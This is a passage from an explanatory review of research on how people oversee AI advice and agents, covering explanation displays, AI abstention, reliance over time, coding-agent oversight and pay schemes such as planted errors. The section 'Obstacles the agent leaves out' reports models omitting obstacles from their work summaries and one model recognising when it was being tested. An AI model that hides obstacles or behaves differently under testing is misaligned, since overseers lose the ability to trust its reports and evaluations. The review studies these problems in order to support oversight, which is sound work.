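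The E-meter rated the emotion in a piece of writing by adding up positive and negative weights for individual words. One version showed only an overall gauge, which filled and turned green for positive writing and emptied and turned red for negative writing. The other also coloured each word according to its weight. Before using either, participants expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After writing about an emotional experience with each version, the 74 people in the analysis were evenly split over which they preferred.

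Some people found the coloured words distracting, although a questionnaire detected no difference in mental workload. Others disliked the colours because they revealed the system's errors. For example, one participant used "isolated" for the most negative thought in the passage, but the system marked the word as unimportant. The plain gauge did not show such errors. About a quarter of those who preferred it believed that it considered the context of the whole passage, but it used the same word weights as the version with coloured words.

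The details could also create false alarms. In a second study, with 12 students, several objected to the slightly negative colour given to the word "I". This colouring was based on earlier research linking frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood. Students also expected the gauge to reflect the balance of green and red words, and were confused when one strongly negative word outweighed several mildly positive ones.

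Springer and Whittaker therefore recommend showing only the overall rating at first. A button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" would show a one-sentence explanation. Pressing it again would highlight the few words that mattered most, and further presses would show the remaining words and then describe the data and the model. People could stop as soon as they were satisfied. Springer and Whittaker tested the gauge and the coloured words, but not this full sequence.

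The proposal makes a system easier to use but conflicts with monitoring. The mistake about "isolated" was visible only in the details, and a person who sees a plausible rating has little reason to ask for them. Springer and Whittaker observe that people keep to simple assumptions about a system until something violates their expectations, so a first screen that hides errors also removes the reason to look further. This matters less for a rating of one's own mood, where the writer already knows the right answer, than for a medical risk score, another use the researchers give for the design.

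A simple first screen could still show the overall rating and mark cases where the details conflict or the AI's confidence is low. People would then have a reason to open the details of those cases, but errors the AI makes confidently would go unmarked.

### When the AI gives no advice

Unlike selective automation, abstention leaves every decision to the person, but it changes their incentive to check. In the earlier example of 100 claims worth £1 each, the AI was right on 97.5% of 80 claims and 60% of the other 20. Suppose looking up a claim now costs 45p.

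If the AI answers the 20 doubtful claims, checking one gains the person 40p on average, less than the 45p it costs, so they accept the advice and get 12 right. If the AI abstains, the person would otherwise have to guess, so checking gains them 50p on average. They look up all 20 claims and get them all right. After paying £9 for the checks, they earn £11 instead of £12, so they make better decisions but end up slightly worse off. Holding back weak advice can thus reverse effort crowd-out. But if the person can't look up the claims, they will guess about 10 correctly, two fewer than with the AI's answers.

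Abstention may also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

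One group knew that the AI would give advice only when it judged that advice would help. This group saw the message "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. The other group received advice every time. On two of the middle decisions, the AI recommended one good option over the other, which was correct but often of little use. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the person had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

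| | Switched, AI always advised | Switched, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance of later advice by 15 points among the 115 people with the highest opinion of their own skills. Among the others, acceptance fell by about five points, which could be due to chance. The response to abstention depended on how people rated themselves, and their actual accuracy before advice did not predict it.

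Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. Those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental burden, because every recommendation that conflicts with a confident person's view takes effort to consider. The self-rated experts reported less burden with abstention, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6 without it, but the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

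The advice that the other group received instead of abstention may explain some of the rest. They were sometimes told to swap a good choice for an equally good one, which might annoy anyone who knows the subject. The researchers found no sign that people who were contradicted more often accepted less advice later. Still, the experiment compares giving no advice with giving rather unhelpful advice, so withholding useful advice might have a different effect.

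The AI was never wrong in this experiment, so accepting its advice could not make a decision worse. In practice, users who accept more advice may monitor it less. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a real system would abstain mainly where its advice was weak. Users who understood this would have good reason to trust the remaining advice more and check it less. In the example of 100 claims, a check costs 45p and gains 2.5p on average, so it is sensible to accept all 80 remaining answers unchecked. However, two of those answers are wrong, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the other 78.

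## Do the effects last in long and real work?

Most of the experiments described so far took place in a single session, whereas someone at work may accept 80 answers, two of them wrong, every week for a year. The AI in the experiments was also often wrong on a quarter to a half of the questions, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. In ordinary work, a good AI makes far fewer mistakes. A person who reads 20 answers a day from an AI that is right 99% of the time gets about one wrong answer in a working week, and may never find out which it was.

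Real work also involves deadlines, which leave less time for checking, and professional responsibility, which may encourage more of it. Warnings also lose their novelty, since a highlight that made someone stop and think in an experiment may appear hundreds of times in a month of real work.

### Weeks of advice, and advice at work

People can learn from long experience with an AI only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants adjusted to the quality of its advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. People seldom get such feedback in everyday use, so more practice with a chatbot may do little to improve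 their judgement of it.

Time alone doesn't seem to make people more independent either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people's conversations with an AI over a month. By the researchers' coding, agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Questioning of the AI rose from 12.8% to 17.7% by the second week, then fell to 15.6% by the fourth. The researchers describe these changes as growing reliance, although people questioned the AI more at the end than at the start.

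A longer study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), surveyed members of an academic institute three times over about six months, asking them about checking instead of observing it. By the last survey, everyone used ChatGPT, and 95.7% used it daily. They remained confident that their solutions were right, but on difficult tasks they were less confident that they could prove it. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the simplest test problem to 47.8% on the most complex. Judging by the percentages, only about 23 people answered the last survey. The difference in accuracy between easy and hard problems is also not evidence that anyone checked less as the months passed.

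In the event-planning experiments, Colombatto and colleagues found that people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more heavily on its advice, although they were no more likely to ask for it. Frequent use might make people less careful, or people who like to hand over work might use AI more often.

In medicine, serious overreliance can follow even a short run of correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, a supposed AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

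| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group wrongly rated more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures to hospitals because the system was simulated. A 30% error rate is also high for a product in use. Radiologists might notice that such a tool was unreliable, or they might become even less watchful with a more accurate one.

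The effects were less dramatic in an actual workplace. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compares auditors' reviews of mental-health notes before and after a language model began recommending scores. Average review time fell from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes per note, about 8%. Auditors passed slightly more notes overall, with much larger shifts on a few items where they agreed closely with the AI. The changes appeared across the group of auditors, not just in a few of them.

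This is consistent with auditors relying on the advice, but they may also have become faster with practice, or found the notes easier to assess. A comparison over time can't separate these explanations, and a shorter review isn't necessarily a worse one.

None of these studies logged how often professionals checked AI advice over months of work. Even laboratory experiments often don't measure checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists several earlier experiments, including a maze task and a difficult quiz, that recorded whether people accepted wrong answers but not whether they tried to verify them. There is therefore very little direct evidence about whether a display keeps people checking in the long run or its effect wears off.

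### After the advice stops

Advice can also affect decisions that the AI doesn't help with. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games an AI showed players the best move at critical moments, in others it only flagged those moments as important, and in others they played without help.

Revealing the move helped players most at that moment, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. After an alert that didn't reveal the move, they thought for longer and played better afterwards. Both kinds of help improved results compared with no help. Alerts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, but weaker players gained less from alerts.

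The alerts resemble the "unsure" category for fact-checkers, since they show people where to work without doing the work for them. But a chess player has to find a move after every alert, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer can ignore a warning. The effects also lasted only for the moves that followed, so the experiment can't show whether alerts would keep working after months of use.

### Better aids, used less efficiently

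*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found that people don't follow good advice closely enough, even after a long run of it. In this experiment, 127 people did a signal detection task, deciding whether a signal was present in unclear information, with and without a diagnostic aid. The aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Every group did worse than it would have with the best possible use of the aid, and the gap was widest with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task.

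This can happen even if people treat good and mediocre aids in exactly the same way. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time alone accepts an aid's advice in a random 80% of cases and uses their own judgement in the rest. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, they score 74%, one point less than if they had accepted everything. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, they score 90%, five points less. The gap grows because overruling the more accurate aid loses more correct answers.

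The same person can show both complacency and disuse. They may skip checks that would have exposed a rare error, and also reject sound advice because it conflicts with a hunch. A display that only makes people more suspicious would worsen disuse as the AI improves.

### How people oversee AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and correcting it. Following this work is harder than judging a single recommendation. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users (eight students and four working professionals) about times they had accepted AI output without evaluating it.

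The interviewees said they checked important work more carefully than trivial work, and checked less when rushed. They also became less careful after the AI had repeatedly done well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately chose not to check, while others realized they hadn't checked only when something went wrong. One person had started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

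Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. Participants had to get each program through a set of automated checks before handing it over. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functions and could miss errors. The agent's code was right in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. In the remaining two, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment identifying the problem. The researchers recorded prompts, edits and test runs, tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses, and measured heart rate and breathing with a watch.

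Participants easily found the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones for which the researchers had a result. They were seldom idle, though.

| What participants did on tasks with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
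| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more defects were fixed in other ways, such as editing the code directly. Of the 43 failures, 23 came after only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its work.

One task shows the difference between running code and evaluating it. The program had to add up a customer's approved charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. One person could run it ten times with ordinary charges and get the right total every time. Testing cancelled charges would be sensible but would also miss the defect. Another person could expose it with a single test of a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should be zero. To evaluate the code, a person has to work out what might be wrong, look for evidence that would reveal it, and interpret that evidence correctly. Counting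 test runs would not measure this, and would score the first person higher even though only the second person's test exposed the defect.

Participants were poor judges of their own success. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed the defect or failed to fix it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze, heart rate and breathing did not reliably indicate success.

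Python beginners fixed about 17% of silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results give little support to the idea that people learn to oversee agents simply by using them.

Feedback may have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks as often as before, on about 91% of tasks, but recognised more of the defects. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

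A visible failure seems to have made people more alert, but a single task with correct code may have been enough to undo the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

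The conditions probably encouraged more checking than an ordinary job would, since the agent's code was wrong in two thirds of the tasks. But nobody's job depended on these programs, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

### Will people adapt?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will get worse with use. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving an agent's actions, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Frequent requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", a form of habituation to warnings in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

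As people do less of the underlying work themselves, they gradually lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

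This position paper reports no new experiment, and the feedback loop is plausible but hypothetical. Some of the evidence for declining skill is self-reported, and some comes from a study of brain activity during essay writing, a task quite different from overseeing an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. If people did, rules designed around today's novice users would soon be out of date. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They also cite the growing number of people who report trouble staying attentive.

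The last point is weaker than it looks, because newer agents may also make fewer mistakes. The first is more convincing when stated in terms of feedback. People who follow a bad search result often find out within seconds, but people who approve code with a silent defect may not find out for months, and by then may not connect the failure with their approval. The programmers improved once they saw their results, so people probably can adapt, but only where they find out what they missed.

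Mitchell and colleagues agree that better records and explanations would help, but doubt that tired people will read them. They propose asking for approval less often, and only for decisions that need human judgement. For example, the agent could finish a unit of work and then present all its changes together. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. The paper doesn't test this combination of measures on anyone.

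### Obstacles the agent leaves out

Any display depends on what the agent reports. Suppose a manager asks an agent to total the sales of 12 branches, and the file for one branch is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 and presents the result as the total without mentioning the missing file, every number in its report may still match a source. Highlighting would have no doubtful claim to mark, and the links would lead to 11 genuine files.

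Such omissions do occur. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading over time. Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use may differ.

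To find an omission, people need a record separate from the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the summary with the raw log of the agent's actions. In the sales example, software could detect that the agent tried to open 12 files but opened only 11. This comparison wouldn't reveal a check that the agent never attempted, unless someone had specified in advance that the check was required.

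### Paying people to check

A display can show people where an error is likely, but it doesn't change what they gain by finding it. Employers can change that gain through pay, but paying for accuracy, which seems the natural choice, is subject to effort crowd-out.

Suppose again that a check costs 20p of effort and always finds any error. If a worker earns a reward $R$ for each right answer and the AI is wrong with probability $p$, checking gains only $pR$ on average, and is worthwhile only if

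$$pR \ge 20\text{p}$$

The reward has to be at least £2 per answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at least £20 if it is wrong 1% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that more elaborate rules, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, could at best slow this growth in the required reward. Spot checks don't solve the problem either, because the AI is nearly always right and a worker who copies it will pass nearly all of them.

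The proposed solution is to plant errors. For a small random share of tasks, $\rho$, the employer already knows the right answer and deliberately displays a wrong one from the AI. The worker earns a bonus $b$ for correcting it. Let $q(e)$ be the chance that effort $e$ finds an error, and $c(e)$ the cost of that effort. A worker who cares only about expected earnings then chooses the effort at which

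$$\rho\, b\, q'(e) = c'(e)$$

The left side is the extra bonus from a little more effort, and the right side is the extra cost of that effort. The AI's own error rate, $p$, doesn't appear, so a better AI no longer weakens the incentive to check. If one answer in 20 is a planted error and a check costs £0.20, a bonus of £4 is enough.

| AI's error rate | Average payment per answer, for accuracy | Average payment per answer, for planted errors |
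|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2 | 20p |
| 1% | £20 | 20p |
| 0.1% | £200 | 20p |

These payments come on top of any basic wage, and planted errors also take work to prepare. The employer can alter an answer from the AI or reuse one of the AI's past mistakes, which are more realistic but may be too few. Workers must not be able to recognise a planted error without checking, or they will check only those. The paper supports the scheme with proofs and with simulations in which workers respond to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so it doesn't show how real people would behave.

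*When Thinking Pays Off* did test pay on people, with a different kind of bonus. Its 180 American participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, shown as one of four bands, then either followed the advice or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p for every right answer, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3p, plus 6p if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

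| | Pay for accuracy | Bonus on every image | Bonus on low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI without trying to solve the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Solved the image but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

All three groups saw the AI's confidence, so the large drop in the first row came from pay rather than the display. Part of that drop wasn't real, because participants admitted choosing to "solve" an image and then repeating the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The second row probably overstates how common this was, since people who really solve an image will often reach the same answer as the AI.

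The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The paper reports a statistically significant improvement from the targeted bonus, but of only one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Even the seven-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is less certain than the paper's statistics imply.

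The targeted bonus also had drawbacks. Participants offered it reported more mental effort and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 for those paid only for accuracy. Participants offered the targeted bonus also followed the AI less on images where it was better than people, 52% of the time compared with 73%. Whether the bonus is worthwhile therefore depends on whether an employer needs each decision to be right or many decisions made quickly.

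Planted errors would fix one weakness of this bonus, because a worker who repeats the AI's answer on a planted error would earn nothing. They would also reward workers for evaluating the AI's answer rather than for running many checks, so the programmer who tried an equal charge and refund would earn the bonus and the one who ran ten uninformative tests would not.

Planted errors could also give reviewers feedback that ordinary work lacks. Someone who reviews 100 answers a day from an AI that is right 99% of the time has about one real error to find. Adding five planted errors raises that to about six, and if the employer reveals the planted ones at the end of the day, the reviewer learns which kinds they miss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors as a signal that someone needs a break or more training, but warn that employers could use the same records for surveillance.

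In a hospital, staff would have to remove every planted error before it could affect a patient. Frequent planted errors might also make the AI seem less reliable than it is and lead people to reject good advice. An organisation could limit this by telling reviewers how many errors it plants, as the payment scheme already assumes.
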